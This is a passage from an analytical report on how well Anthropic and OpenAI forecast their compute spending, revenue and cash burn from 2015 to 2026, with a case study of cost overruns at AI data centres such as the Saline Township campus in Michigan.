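| Third | $17.0 billion | $67.8 billion | $42.2 billion | 1.6 |

These ratios understate the error in forecasting demand, because Anthropic couldn't earn revenue from customers it had no compute to serve.

Amodei's DealBook range also turned out too low. Revenue for the first nine months was $33.2 billion, so another quarter like the third would bring the year to about $50 billion. If he meant the annual rate at the end of the year, as his figures for earlier years suggest, Anthropic had passed $50 billion by the third quarter, when its annual rate was about $68 billion. On the curve assumed above, a rate at least that high had about a 1.6% chance, or about 13% if $20 billion and $50 billion were only meant to contain the middle half of outcomes. He may have been surprised by an unlikely result, but more plausibly his range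 was too narrow.

Amodei blamed this growth for Anthropic's "difficulties with compute". The deals Anthropic had announced in April could not relieve the shortage quickly. Its deal with Google and Broadcom covers about 3.5 gigawatts spread over 2027 to 2031, according to inter.capital. Amazon agreed to provide up to five gigawatts.

SpaceX already had chips running. Its prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), says that Anthropic's capacity at the two Colossus sites would build up during May and June at a reduced fee before the full monthly rent applied. The 90-day exit clause protects Anthropic if demand falls but also lets SpaceX take the chips back. Anthropic kept adding to the original contract, which was worth at most $45 billion, and by October its deals with SpaceX were worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini,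 2026).

Even so, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter, about half of its compute spending. It has not published the premium it paid. If short-term compute cost 50% more than compute under long contracts, under-ordering cost Anthropic about $1.7 billion that quarter. If it cost twice as much, under-ordering cost $2.5 billion. Either amount is a serious expense that Anthropic could survive, whereas overbuying by the same factor could have bankrupted it. This difference is the best argument for Amodei's caution, though the estimates leave out any customers who went to rivals and the research that Anthropic postponed.

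Anthropic's profits partly fit Amodei's theory that labs make money when they underestimate demand. The company had told investors it would become profitable in 2028, but it made an operating profit in the second quarter of 2026. However, Amodei assumes that a lab with too little compute will use less of it for research. Anthropic instead rented more compute, which contributed to its operating loss in the third quarter.

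Anthropic underestimated the compute it would need, as the record of railways and weapons would predict, but it did so because it had more customers than expected. Railways that go over budget usually carry fewer passengers than planned. This is also only one company in one good year, and people quote Amodei's forecasts so often partly because Anthropic grew so fast. A lab with disappointing sales would have overestimated the compute it needed.

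### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic responded to the shortage by signing much larger contracts. Journalists who read the prospectus it filed on October 26, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), put the total between about $475 billion and $800 billion. Later amendments raised the total again.

| Total | Reported by | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| $475 billion to $750 billion | Kahn | Cloud purchases; the higher figure adds chip leases |
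| $542 billion to $567 billion | Forlini | $417 billion of compute deals, plus $125 billion to $150 billion for capacity starting in 2028–2031 |
| $630 billion | Tully | Seven contracts for infrastructure services and equipment leases |
| About $800 billion | Mowshowitz | All compute commitments |
| $895.4 billion | EconoTimes | Purchases and leases in the amendment of November 2, including deals signed after September |
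| $900.9 billion | EconoTimes | The same, in the amendment of November 10 |

Forlini's total of roughly $550 billion leaves out $125.2 billion of rent on equipment for data centres that Anthropic will fit out itself, which she reports separately. Adding that rent and the SpaceX deals brings the total to between $788 billion and $813 billion. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a matching figure of roughly $800 billion. The match may be partly luck, because some of the SpaceX money could already be in the $417 billion.

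The totals also differ in how they treat contracts without a fixed price. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026), Anthropic estimates that such contracts could cost $150 billion to $175 billion on top of the $895.4 billion. Forlini's $125 billion to $150 billion is probably an earlier version of this estimate. If so, her total includes these contracts, while the larger official total excludes them. With them included, Anthropic expects to pay more than $1 trillion. About $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion is less firm, because Anthropic can terminate the contracts or because they begin only if certain conditions are met.

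The payment dates are a better guide to the risk of bankruptcy than the totals. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) puts the payments due at $70.7 billion in the twelve months after September 2026 and a total of $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. At the third quarter's rate, revenue would be $67.8 billion a year, almost enough to cover the first year's payments. From October 2027 to the end of 2030, the payments average about $117 billion a year, or 1.7 times that revenue.

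If revenue stopped growing, Anthropic would earn about $288 billion by the end of 2030. Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion, and CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that its share sale in November raised $81.3 billion. These three sums total about $500 billion, which would cover the committed compute but leave only about $49 billion for staff and everything else over more than four years. Anthropic would probably run short of money near the end of the decade unless it cancelled contracts or raised more.

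To meet these commitments, Anthropic therefore needs its revenue to grow somewhat and then hold up for a long time, but it doesn't need tenfold growth to continue. Its revenue may not hold up, because customers haven't made matching commitments. Kahn reports that many can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. In June 2026 Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue that it had not yet earned, less than a sixth of what it owes for compute in the following year.

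### Signs of weaker demand

Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Growth of 47% a quarter compounds to about 4.6-fold a year, slightly below the fivefold rate that Amodei had said would bankrupt a lab that bought enough compute for tenfold growth. Anthropic avoided bankruptcy because it hadn't bought for tenfold growth and because its revenue was already far ahead of plan.

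It is unclear how much of the slowdown came from weaker demand. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic lost ground to OpenAI because customers disliked several of Anthropic's new models, and he expected growth to pick up in the fourth quarter. Price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced the increase in revenue by about $600 million, and without them growth would have been about 52%. Anthropic may also have had too little compute to sell more, though the $5.0 billion of short-term rentals should have eased the shortage.

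Rijo reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900% at the end of September, meaning that customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much. But much of that growth took place in the first half of the year, so a recent change would take time to show up in the figure. Anthropic warned investors that it expects growth to decline over time.

A glut of chips would probably lower short-term rental prices first, because companies with idle chips would compete to lease them. Anthropic paid a premium for short-term compute, which suggests that chips are still scarce, but this is one buyer's experience. Prices under its multi-year contracts may also be low because Anthropic signed them before rents rose, in which case the premium could persist for a while even if rents had begun to fall.

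### Four questions that divide the three views

The three views make different predictions about how labs' forecasts fail, and four questions separate them.

| Question | Labs resemble builders of large projects | Compute trends can be extrapolated | Demand is the main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have labs' own forecasts of spending been too low? | Yes, usually | No, they should be close | Sometimes; errors follow revenue in both directions |
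| Do data centres cost more and take longer than planned? | Yes | Not by much, or the trend would have broken | Possibly, but misjudged sales matter more |
| Can anyone define how much compute advanced AI requires? | Only then can anyone measure an overrun | Only then does a trend give a date | It matters less, because labs buy what revenue can support |
| Would the record of similar projects have improved the forecasts? | Yes | Less than the trend itself | Only a record of how fast-growing companies' sales turned out |

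Anthropic's experience shows why low spending forecasts alone cannot establish which view is right, since both the first view and the third can explain a lab that spends twice what it expected. If demand was the cause, the lab's revenue forecast should have been too low as well. If the lab was too optimistic about its costs, it would have paid more than expected for the same amount of work, whatever happened to sales. Investors and journalists have followed OpenAI's forecasts of revenue and cash burn for several years, which provides a longer record for checking both explanations.

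## Whether OpenAI's own forecasts were too low

OpenAI has usually spent more than it forecast. Its revenue has also beaten its forecasts, but by less, so stronger demand explains only part of the extra spending. The earliest evidence comes from emails disclosed through a lawsuit by Elon Musk, one of the company's founders. Journalists, chiefly at the technology news site The Information, obtained most of the later figures from documents that OpenAI had shown investors.

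### Early estimates, 2015 to 2019

When Sam Altman and Greg Brockman were setting up OpenAI as a non-profit in 2015, they planned to raise $100 million. Elon Musk told them to announce $1 billion, because a smaller sum would sound "hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending". In the same message, reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, he called the commitment real and promised to cover whatever other donors did not. *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (OpenAI, 2024) reports that by March 2024 the non-profit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else. The total of roughly $135 million is 14% of the public pledge and about $35 million more than Altman and Brockman had planned to raise.

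In February 2016, Ilya Sutskever, the co-founder who led OpenAI's research, told Musk that big computing clusters were well worth having but mattered less than good ideas. By June 2017, when OpenAI was training a program to play the video game Dota 2, he had come to think that 95% of progress came from running big experiments quickly. He wanted ten times as many GPUs (the chips that do most of the training) within two months.

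In his email of July 12, 2017, which OpenAI (2024) published in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, he estimated that an expansion of the cluster from 600 GPUs to 5,000 would cost at most $12 million to buy and $5 million to $6 million to run over the next year. He wrote that hardware spending would then have to grow exponentially, but that "AGI can ultimately be built with less than $10B in hardware". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system with human-like ability across many kinds of task.

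Sutskever's $10 billion forecast was almost certainly too low for the route OpenAI took, though it can't be scored exactly because he gave no date and people disagree about what would count as AGI. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $14 billion on research compute alone in 2024 and 2025. Most of that was rent, and buying the hardware would have cost more. The Abilene data centre cost $31.2 billion, more than three times Sutskever's figure.

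The same email contains a possible reason for the error. Sutskever expected AI hardware to become ten times faster every year for four or five years, which compounds to at least 10,000-fold. Chips' performance per dollar has improved 1.49-fold a year since 2023, or about fivefold over four years at that rate. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because his was for speed rather than performance per dollar, but anyone who expected a 10,000-fold improvement would have thought $10 billion would buy an enormous amount of computing.

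OpenAI wrote in 2024 that its leaders realised in early 2017 that they would need "billions of dollars per year". It was then fighting Musk's lawsuit over its change to a for-profit structure, and a huge need for capital helps to justify that change. Sutskever's email is better evidence of what the leaders believed at the time. The email is compatible with billions a year only if the effort was to last a few years.

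In December 2018, ten months after leaving OpenAI, Musk told its leaders that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough, and that they needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". He was right about the scale, but OpenAI did not need the money as soon as he said. Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019. That October, Altman predicted that OpenAI would need more capital than any non-profit had ever raised (Vanian, 2019, *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised*).

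| Date | Audience | Figure | Type | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2015 | Public | $1 billion in funding | Commitment, without a contract | About $135 million in donations |
| July 2017 | Musk and Brockman | $17–18 million for a larger cluster | One-year forecast, upper bound | About $30 million of compute in 2017 |
| July 2017 | Musk and Brockman | Under $10 billion of hardware for AGI | Forecast with no date | About $14 billion of research compute in 2024–2025 alone |
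| December 2018 | OpenAI's leaders | Billions per year at once | Musk's estimate of the need | Compute spending probably reached $2 billion a year around 2023 |
| October 2019 | Conference audience | More capital than any non-profit had raised | Forecast with no date | Over $100 billion in cash by September 2026 |

The forecast for the larger cluster and its outcome cover periods that overlap by only half a year, and the $30 million may include other machines, so comparing them doesn't give a reliable error ratio. The 2023 date is interpolated from OpenAI's compute spending in 2017 and 2024.

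### Compute spending since 2017

Brockman gave the figure for 2017 when he testified in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026. *OpenAI projects $50 billion spending on computing power this year, Brockman says* (Rooprai, 2026) reports that he also expected OpenAI to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. OpenAI spent about $7 billion in 2024 and, according to press reports that Epoch AI cites, $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025.

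Spending therefore grew about 2.2-fold a year from 2017 to 2024. Extrapolating at that rate would have given a forecast of $15.3 billion for 2025, with an error ratio of 1.05. The forecast for 2026 would have been $33 billion, which would miss a large acceleration and have an error ratio of 1.5 if Brockman's forecast is right. The growth rate rests on only two data points, one of them partly a forecast, and nobody is known to have made this extrapolation at the time.

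### Successive forecasts of cash burn

OpenAI's forecasts of cash burn are easier to follow than its compute forecasts because it revised them for the same calendar years. In early 2025 it expected to burn $46 billion over four years and then generate cash. Wong (2025) reported in *OpenAI says spending to rise to $115 billion through 2029* that by September OpenAI had raised the total through 2029 to $115 billion, about $80 billion more than it had previously forecast. In February 2026 OpenAI added about $111 billion to its forecast through 2030.

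The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* gives the figures for each year. The December column comes from The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Year | Early 2025 | September 2025 | February 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 7 | 9 | 8 (outcome) | |
| 2026 | 8 | 17 | 25 | 45 |
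| 2027 | 20 | 35 | 57 | 40 |
| 2028 | 11 | 47 | 85 | |
| 2029 | surplus of 12 | 8 | 51 | |
| 2030 | surplus of 41 | surplus of 38 | surplus of 39 | |

Press reports of these documents sometimes differ. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Forecasts Spending Will Jump to $115 Billion Through 2029* (2025) gives the surplus that OpenAI originally expected in 2029 as $2 billion, while The Decoder gives it as $12 billion. The Decoder's figure is probably right, because only that figure fits an increase of $80 billion.

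OpenAI's forecasts of its 2025 cash burn were good. It burned about $1 billion more than it had expected at the start of the year and slightly less than it expected in September. For 2026, it is on course to burn $45 billion, which exceeds its three successive forecasts by $37 billion, $28 billion and $20 billion. The last of these gaps equals 57% of the year's expected revenue. The Information describes $45 billion as roughly 80% above the earlier forecast, which implies a forecast of $25 billion, the February figure.

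In June, OpenAI's forecast that it would burn $45 billion in 2026 looked much too high. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Ran Through $3.7 Billion in Q1 2026* (2026) reports that the company burned $3.7 billion in the first quarter, a pace of less than $15 billion a year. To reach $45 billion, it would have to burn an average of nearly $14 billion in each of the other three quarters.

OpenAI's total spending in 2025 shows that a change of definition can look like a forecasting error. Investor documents from that summer put the year's spending at about $22 billion (Smith, 2025, *OpenAI says it plans to report stunning annual losses through 2028*), while audited accounts put it at $34 billion (Zitron, 2026, *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*). Actual spending divided by the forecast gives an error ratio of 1.5. But the forecast was $9 billion more than forecast revenue,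 exactly the amount of cash that OpenAI expected to burn, so it probably covered only cash costs. Company accounts also count non-cash costs, such as paying employees in shares. Adding the actual burn of $8 billion to revenue of $13.1 billion gives cash spending of about $21 billion, for a ratio of 0.96.

### From $1.4 trillion to $600 billion to $856 billion

OpenAI's long-range totals for compute and infrastructure have varied far more than its forecasts for the next year.

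| Date | Audience | Figure | What it covers | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Public | $500 billion | Stargate data centres, with several partners | Target |
| September 2025 | Investors | Over $150 billion | Probably inference only, to 2030 | Forecast |
| November 2025 | Public | About $1.4 trillion | Infrastructure over eight years | Described as commitments |
| February 2026 | Investors | About $600 billion | Compute to 2030 | Target |
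| February 2026 | Investors | $665 billion | Training and running models to 2030 | Forecast |
| 2026, month unknown | Investors | About $750 billion | Compute to 2030 | Forecast |
| July 2026 | A party to a computing deal | About $856 billion | Compute and infrastructure, 2026–2030 | Forecast |

OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced Stargate as a plan to invest $500 billion in American data centres over four years. The deadline is still about two years away. Several companies were to provide the money, so the $500 billion is not a forecast of what OpenAI itself would pay.

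Reports differ on what the $150 billion in the September 2025 forecast covers. Wong describes it as computing costs in general, while The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion* (2025) applies it to inference alone. The second version is much more plausible. OpenAI's revenue and burn forecasts at the time imply total spending of about $626 billion from 2025 to 2030. If only $150 billion of that were for compute, the other $476 billion would have gone to other expenses, which is unlikely for a company whose main cost is compute. Dividing the later $665 billion by $150 billion would therefore greatly exaggerate the revision.

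Altman made the $1.4 trillion total public in a post, writing that OpenAI was "looking at commitments of about $1.4 trillion over the next 8 years" (quoted in Bort, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI has $20B ARR*). This wording is vaguer than saying that OpenAI had signed contracts for that amount. The venture investor Tunguz counted $1.15 trillion of commitments between 2025 and 2035, including $300 billion to Oracle from 2027 to 2031 and $38 billion to Amazon over seven years.

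Three months later, OpenAI was telling investors that it planned to spend about $600 billion by 2030 (Ghaffary, 2026, *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030*). That is less than half the earlier total of $1.4 trillion, but the earlier total covered more years and perhaps more kinds of spending. Spread evenly over eight years, $1.4 trillion would come to $875 billion in the first five. The real cut was therefore probably closer to 30%, or less if OpenAI planned to do most of the spending late in the period.

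The July presentation then put the figure at $856 billion. Stan (2026) points out in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that this is 43% above February's $600 billion target, but that the July total covers "computing power and infrastructure" while February's covered compute. Some of the increase may therefore come from a broader definition. OpenAI's February forecast of $665 billion for training and running models was already 11% above the target it gave investors that month.

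None of these totals can be compared with actual results yet, so the revisions don't establish that any of them was too low. The size of the revisions does show how uncertain the forecasts are, since OpenAI's estimates for roughly the same period differed by about $250 billion within six months.

### How spending can rise while burn falls

The July presentation forecast that OpenAI would burn $278 billion from 2026 to 2030, down from about $305 billion in a May projection. Stan contrasts this improvement with the increase in planned compute spending since February. It would be fairer to measure both changes from the same date. February's yearly forecasts add up to a net burn of $179 billion for the same five years, so the burn forecast also rose by about $99 billion between February and July. No compute total from May is public, so it is unclear from public figures whether planned compute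 spending rose or fell as the burn forecast came down.

Spending can rise while burn falls if revenue rises faster, as in OpenAI's forecasts for 2027. In February it expected $62 billion of revenue and a burn of $57 billion, which implies payments of about $119 billion. In December it expected $105 billion of revenue and a burn of $40 billion, which implies payments of $145 billion. Forecast payments rose by $26 billion while forecast burn fell by $17 billion.

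The other way is for somebody else to pay the upfront cost. Suppose a partner builds a $50 billion data centre that opens at the start of 2029, and OpenAI rents it for ten years at $8 billion a year. By the end of 2030 OpenAI would have paid $16 billion in rent, instead of the $50 billion it would have paid to build the data centre itself. A presentation that counts everything built for OpenAI would include the full $50 billion, but a forecast of OpenAI's burn through 2030 would include only the $16 billion.

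Under that hypothetical lease, OpenAI would owe another $64 billion after 2030. A lower five-year burn therefore doesn't necessarily mean that OpenAI owes less or needs less capital in total. Its partners have to raise the money instead, and they will expect OpenAI to repay it with a profit.

The burn in the December forecasts also depends on revenue tripling next year. OpenAI now expects to burn $85 billion over 2026 and 2027, close to the $82 billion it expected in February. But if it earned only the $62 billion forecast in February for 2027 and still paid out $145 billion, it would burn $83 billion in that year alone. It could presumably cut some of its spending in that case, but not what it has promised under binding contracts.

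### Why 2026 went over forecast

Lower revenue was not the cause. OpenAI forecast $30 billion of revenue for 2026 in both September 2025 and February 2026, and by December it expected $35 billion. Its 2025 revenue was slightly above forecast, at $13.1 billion.

OpenAI's revenue forecasts for individual products were less accurate than its forecast of total revenue, where the errors partly cancelled out. In September 2025 the company cut $5 billion from its five-year revenue forecast for its API, which lets other companies' software use its models, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI's ballooning costs, falling API forecasts could ripple through AI partner stacks* (2025). It also cut its forecast for AI agents by about $26 billion, but raised the one for ChatGPT by more. ChatGPT then missed a target of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, reaching 910 million by February 2026.

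Adding forecast revenue to forecast burn gives a rough figure for the cash OpenAI expected to pay out, ignoring differences between the dates of sales and payments:

| Forecast for 2026 | Revenue | Burn | Implied cash paid out |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $30 billion | $17 billion | $47 billion |
| February 2026 | $30 billion | $25 billion | $55 billion |
| December 2026 | $35 billion | $45 billion | $80 billion |

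The first revision came mainly from training. In September OpenAI expected to spend up to $19 billion on training models in 2026, and in February it expected $32 billion. The $13 billion increase is larger than the whole increase in implied payments, while the revenue forecast did not change. OpenAI had also spent about $2 billion more than it budgeted for training in 2025, by its September estimate. Customer demand can't directly explain these increases. OpenAI either needed more compute than expected for the research it had planned, or decided to do more research. Only the first would be an overrun in the sense used for railways, and the forecasts don't show which happened.

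The second revision was larger. OpenAI's payments are now 1.45 times the February forecast, while its revenue is about 1.17 times the forecast. If payments had risen in proportion to revenue, they would have increased by about $9 billion. The other $16 billion comes from OpenAI paying out about $2.29 for each dollar of revenue instead of $1.83.

Higher prices can explain some of that $16 billion. Epoch AI attributes the roughly 30% rise in chip rents in early 2026 partly to OpenAI and Anthropic competing for scarce compute. If OpenAI had paid 30% more for all $50 billion of compute it planned for the year, its costs would have risen by $15 billion. The real effect must have been much smaller, because long contracts fix the price of most of its capacity. So most of the increase is probably for more compute or for things other than compute. 金融界's *OpenAI烧钱速度失控？* (2026), a Chinese summary of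 The Information's December report, lists consumer devices and a custom chip called Jalapeno as additional expenses, but doesn't give their costs.

The evidence about prices is better for 2025. Demand for ChatGPT and the API exceeded OpenAI's expectations that year, so it had to buy expensive compute at short notice, as Anthropic did a year later. OpenAI's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers, was 33% instead of the planned 46%. Serving customers therefore cost about $8.8 billion, $1.7 billion more than it would have at the planned margin. Buying late accounts for at most that $1.7 billion, because some of it may have come from customers, including the many who pay nothing, using more compute per dollar of revenue than expected. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1*, the margin rose to 39% in the first quarter of 2026.

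OpenAI ran short of compute even though, Smith reports, it expected to spend almost $100 billion on backup capacity for unforeseen demand. Altman said that having too little compute was both a more likely and a more serious risk for the company than having too much, whereas Amodei emphasized the risk of bankruptcy. But capacity arriving in 2027 or later could not help in 2025, so even a company that plans to over-order can end up paying short-notice prices.

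Some of the 2026 spending may also be for capacity to meet demand in 2027. A company that expects revenue to triple next year needs much of the additional capacity at the start of the year, and may have to pay deposits or rent on it before customers arrive. In that case, demand would explain more than the $9 billion attributed to it above. If revenue reaches $105 billion in 2027 and burn is near $40 billion, the extra spending in 2026 was probably early investment. If revenue falls well short, then after two years of underestimating demand, OpenAI will have overestimated it.

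### Whether the public figures were bargaining positions

Huge compute targets can help a lab secure chips and capital, so totals such as $1.4 trillion may be starting positions for negotiation. If so, it would be a mistake to score them as forecasts.

Musk's 2015 email is the clearest evidence that OpenAI's figures were chosen for their effect on an audience. He chose $1 billion for how it would compare with Google's and Facebook's spending, and OpenAI received about a seventh of it. The later totals also varied with the audience in ways that would help OpenAI negotiate. In February 2026, it was seeking more than $100 billion from investors, some of whom were worried about its costs, and it gave them the relatively modest figure of $600 billion. In July, it gave $856 billion in a presentation for a computing deal, where a large figure would make it a more attractive customer. However, the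 totals could also differ because OpenAI defined them differently, and the contrast is weaker because it gave investors a figure of $750 billion at some point in 2026.

Altman gave a similarly favourable account of OpenAI's finances when a podcast host asked him how a company with $13 billion of revenue could make $1.4 trillion of commitments. "We're doing well more revenue than that," he replied (Ma, 2025). OpenAI's revenue for the whole of 2025 turned out to be $13.1 billion. His answer was reasonable only if he meant annualised revenue, which passed $20 billion by the end of the year.

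But bargaining does not explain the spending record. If OpenAI had inflated its compute plans to impress suppliers, its actual spending should have fallen short of them, and in 2026 its payments are far above the forecasts it gave investors. Its forecasts for the year's compute also look fairly consistent across audiences. The February documents included $32 billion for training. If OpenAI expected a gross margin of 52%, the bottom of its forecast range for future years, serving customers would cost about another $14 billion. The total of $46 billion is close to the $50 billion that Brockman gave under oath three months later. A high figure suited OpenAI in court, where it was defending its need for a structure that could raise a lot of capital, but Brockman doesn't seem to have exaggerated much.

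The gradual rise in the burn forecasts fits strategic misrepresentation better. OpenAI raised its forecast of 2026 cash burn from $8 billion to $17 billion and then to $25 billion, and in September 2025 it moved its first year of positive cash flow from 2029 to 2030. But it doesn't seem to have exaggerated its revenue forecasts, since revenue has been higher than forecast in both years. Most of the leaked figures are ones OpenAI showed investors, so outsiders can't check whether its managers privately expected to burn more.

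Investors seem less impressed by the size of OpenAI's plans than they once were. In September 2026, OpenAI hoped to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By December it was seeking $20 billion at $1.25 trillion and had given investors more time to decide (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*). 金融界 reports that it has also postponed its stock-market listing to the first half of 2027. OpenAI had more than $100 billion in cash at the end of September, so it can absorb the $20 billion miss in 2026. To absorb many more like it, OpenAI would have to raise money from investors who have seen its forecasts rise repeatedly.

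## Whether AI data centres cost more and take longer than planned

Some of OpenAI's extra spending could come from data centres that cost more than their builders planned. Of all AI projects, a data centre of a stated capacity is the most like a railway or a dam, so the record of overruns on such projects should apply to it more directly than to a lab's whole budget. AI data centres often open late, particularly when their developers are new to the business. There is much less evidence on whether they go over budget, because developers rarely publish both a detailed budget and a final cost.

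### Price, volume and delay

A company that spends more on data centres in a year than it planned may have paid more for each one or built more of them. Delays at first reduce a year's spending, because they push some of it into the following year.

Suppose a cloud company plans to build ten identical halls in a year at $1 billion each. Prices then rise 10%, and strong demand persuades the company to build fifteen halls instead of ten. Electricians and transformers are scarce, so the builders finish only 80% of the work by December. The error ratio for the year's spending is the product of the three changes:

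price × volume × share of work done on time = 1.1 × 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.32

The company spends $13.2 billion, 32% more than planned, although each hall costs only 10% more than planned. Without the delay, it would have spent $16.5 billion. The other $3.3 billion will appear in next year's accounts, where it may look like a new increase. If the company had kept to ten halls, it would have spent $8.8 billion and appeared to be under budget, even though every hall cost more than planned and a fifth of the work was late.

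### The Saline Township campus

A campus in Saline Township, Michigan, is one AI site with several published prices. Related Digital, a property developer, is building it for Oracle, which will install the chips and sell the computing to OpenAI. When the companies announced the project in October 2025, Axios' *OpenAI data center planned near Ann Arbor* (2025) gave its cost as more than $7 billion, citing the Wall Street Journal. In April 2026, Related Digital (2026) announced financing for what it now called a $16 billion campus. *A data center went from a $7 billion price tag* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that the developer did not respond to questions about the difference. Taken at face value, the overrun is 129%, slightly worse than the average overrun for nuclear plants in Flyvbjerg's data.

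The campus stayed about the same size between the announcement and the financing. Related Digital (2025) announced three single-storey buildings of 550,000 square feet each, on 250 acres, with more than a gigawatt of capacity. *Massive data center project announced for Michigan* (Carmody, 2025) reported at the time that the local utility had signed a contract to supply 1.4 gigawatts. After the financing, ENR's *Oracle's $16B Michigan Data Center Secures Financing as Power Contracts Face Appeals* listed the same three buildings on the same 250 acres, drawing 1,383 megawatts. It also mentioned a core building of about 80,000 square feet and two substations. Even if these were late additions, the core building adds only about 5% to the floor area.

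With volume unchanged and no reported delay, the whole increase would seem to be price. But people have valued this one campus in at least six ways:

| Date | Figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | $4.8 billion | Settlement of the developer's lawsuit against the township |
| October 2025 | Over $7 billion | Press report at the announcement |
| December 2025 | $10 billion | A financing deal that fell through |
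| April 2026 | $16 billion | The completed financing |
| June 2026 | $46–56 billion | The $16 billion plus Oracle's estimate for chips and networking |
| Mid-2026 | $43 billion | Oracle's request for a tax break |

The first and last figures come from Michigan Public's *Saline Township approves smaller-than-planned tax breaks for Open AI data center* (2026). Oracle wanted a 50% tax reduction based on the $43 billion valuation, but the township used the $4.8 billion one. The roughly ninefold difference between these valuations is not a forecasting error.

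Chips probably don't explain the rise from $7 billion to $16 billion. WRE News' *Related to Build $7 Billion Michigan Data Center for OpenAI-Oracle's Stargate Project* (2025) reports that Related is building the facilities and Oracle is supplying the racks and GPUs. Bridge Michigan reports that the $16 billion covers only construction and development, and that equipping the buildings would cost Oracle about $40 billion more.

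Financing may explain part of the difference. *Oracle data center plan hit as Blue Owl walks* (Business Recorder, 2025) reports that the investment firm Blue Owl Capital dropped out of the $10 billion deal in December and that lenders were asking for stricter terms. According to Oladimeji (2026), Bank of America eventually sold $14 billion of bonds paying 7.5% a year. Interest from April 2026 to the end of 2027, when the builders expect to finish, would come to about $1.75 billion. If the $16 billion includes that interest and the $7 billion did not, interest accounts for about a fifth of the difference.

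Batteries could account for a little more of the increase. The local utility agreed to buy $1.6 billion of batteries for eight storage systems, five of which will support the campus, according to Planet Detroit. Oracle is paying for the storage, though perhaps not out of the $16 billion. Even counting all of the interest and batteries, more than $5 billion of the increase remains unexplained.

October's figure may not be the right baseline either. Flyvbjerg and colleagues measure overruns from the estimate at the final investment decision. Investors put up their money in April 2026, when the estimate was already $16 billion, so by that measure the campus has no overrun yet. But construction had started a few months earlier, when the latest public figure was $10 billion, and the overrun from that figure is 60%.

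The rise in building costs from $7 billion to $16 billion matters less for OpenAI and Oracle than its size suggests, because the chips cost far more than the buildings. If the equipment was always going to cost $30 billion to $40 billion, the increase raises the total by 19% to 24%. That is close to the overruns of roads and fossil-fuel power stations, and far below those of nuclear plants.

### Construction prices

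General inflation in data centre costs explains very little of the increase at Saline. Turner & Townsend, a construction consultancy, compared costs in 52 markets and found that traditional data centres cost 5.5% more per watt in 2025 than a year earlier. Tolomia cites a forecast by the property firm JLL of a further 6% rise in 2026. At that rate, prices would have risen about 3% between the October announcement and the April financing, which would raise $7 billion to $7.2 billion. Turner & Townsend also found that AI data centres in the US cost 7% to 10% more than traditional ones of similar capacity. Even if the original $7 billion left out this premium, adding the full 10% brings the total to only $7.9 billion.

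The $7 billion was more likely too low from the start, or covered only part of the work. JLL expects the average data centre to cost $11.3 million per megawatt in 2026, without the chips. At a gigawatt, $7 billion is $7 million per megawatt, well below even the $10 million to $12 million that Tolomia gives for standard buildings. The later price of $16 million per megawatt is high but not extraordinary, since AI facilities can reach $20 million or more. (That upper figure is hard to square with a premium of 7% to 10%, and probably reflects unusually dense designs.)

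Some measures of cost have risen much faster than Turner & Townsend's. The average US data centre cost $960 per square foot in the year to November 2025, up from $534 a year earlier, according to the data firm ConstructConnect. Much of this 80% rise probably reflects extra capacity rather than higher prices, because AI data centres hold far more power and cooling equipment per square foot than older ones. Cost per watt is the better measure for a lab, which is paying for the capacity to run chips.

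In Turner & Townsend's survey, almost half of respondents said bids had risen by 6% to 15% over the past year, and another 21% reported larger rises. The 5.5% figure may therefore understate what developers were paying for new contracts. The price of large power transformers has risen 77% since 2019, and the average wait for one reached 128 weeks in 2025. A typical data centre takes 12 to 18 months to build, so a developer that ordered transformers when construction began could wait about a year for power after the building was finished. This kind of shortage therefore affects a project's schedule more than its costs.

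### How many projects run late

In April 2026 the Financial Times reported that almost 40% of US data-centre projects due to finish that year were at risk of running more than three months late. The estimate came from SynMax, which monitors construction by satellite. Its analysts look for milestones such as cleared land and foundations, then check them against permits, public statements and interviews, as Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* explains.

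This forecast cannot be scored until the year is over. In June, SynMax's *Datacenter Delays are a $3 Billion Earnings Problem* (2026) reported that several projects due in the next few quarters were running ahead of public expectations, while companies had put off about 4.5 gigawatts of capacity until late 2027. Half of the projects originally due in the last quarter of 2025 had cleared their land by June 2024, about a year and a half earlier. Many of those due in late 2027 had not cleared theirs a similar time before their deadline, which suggests that more delays are coming.

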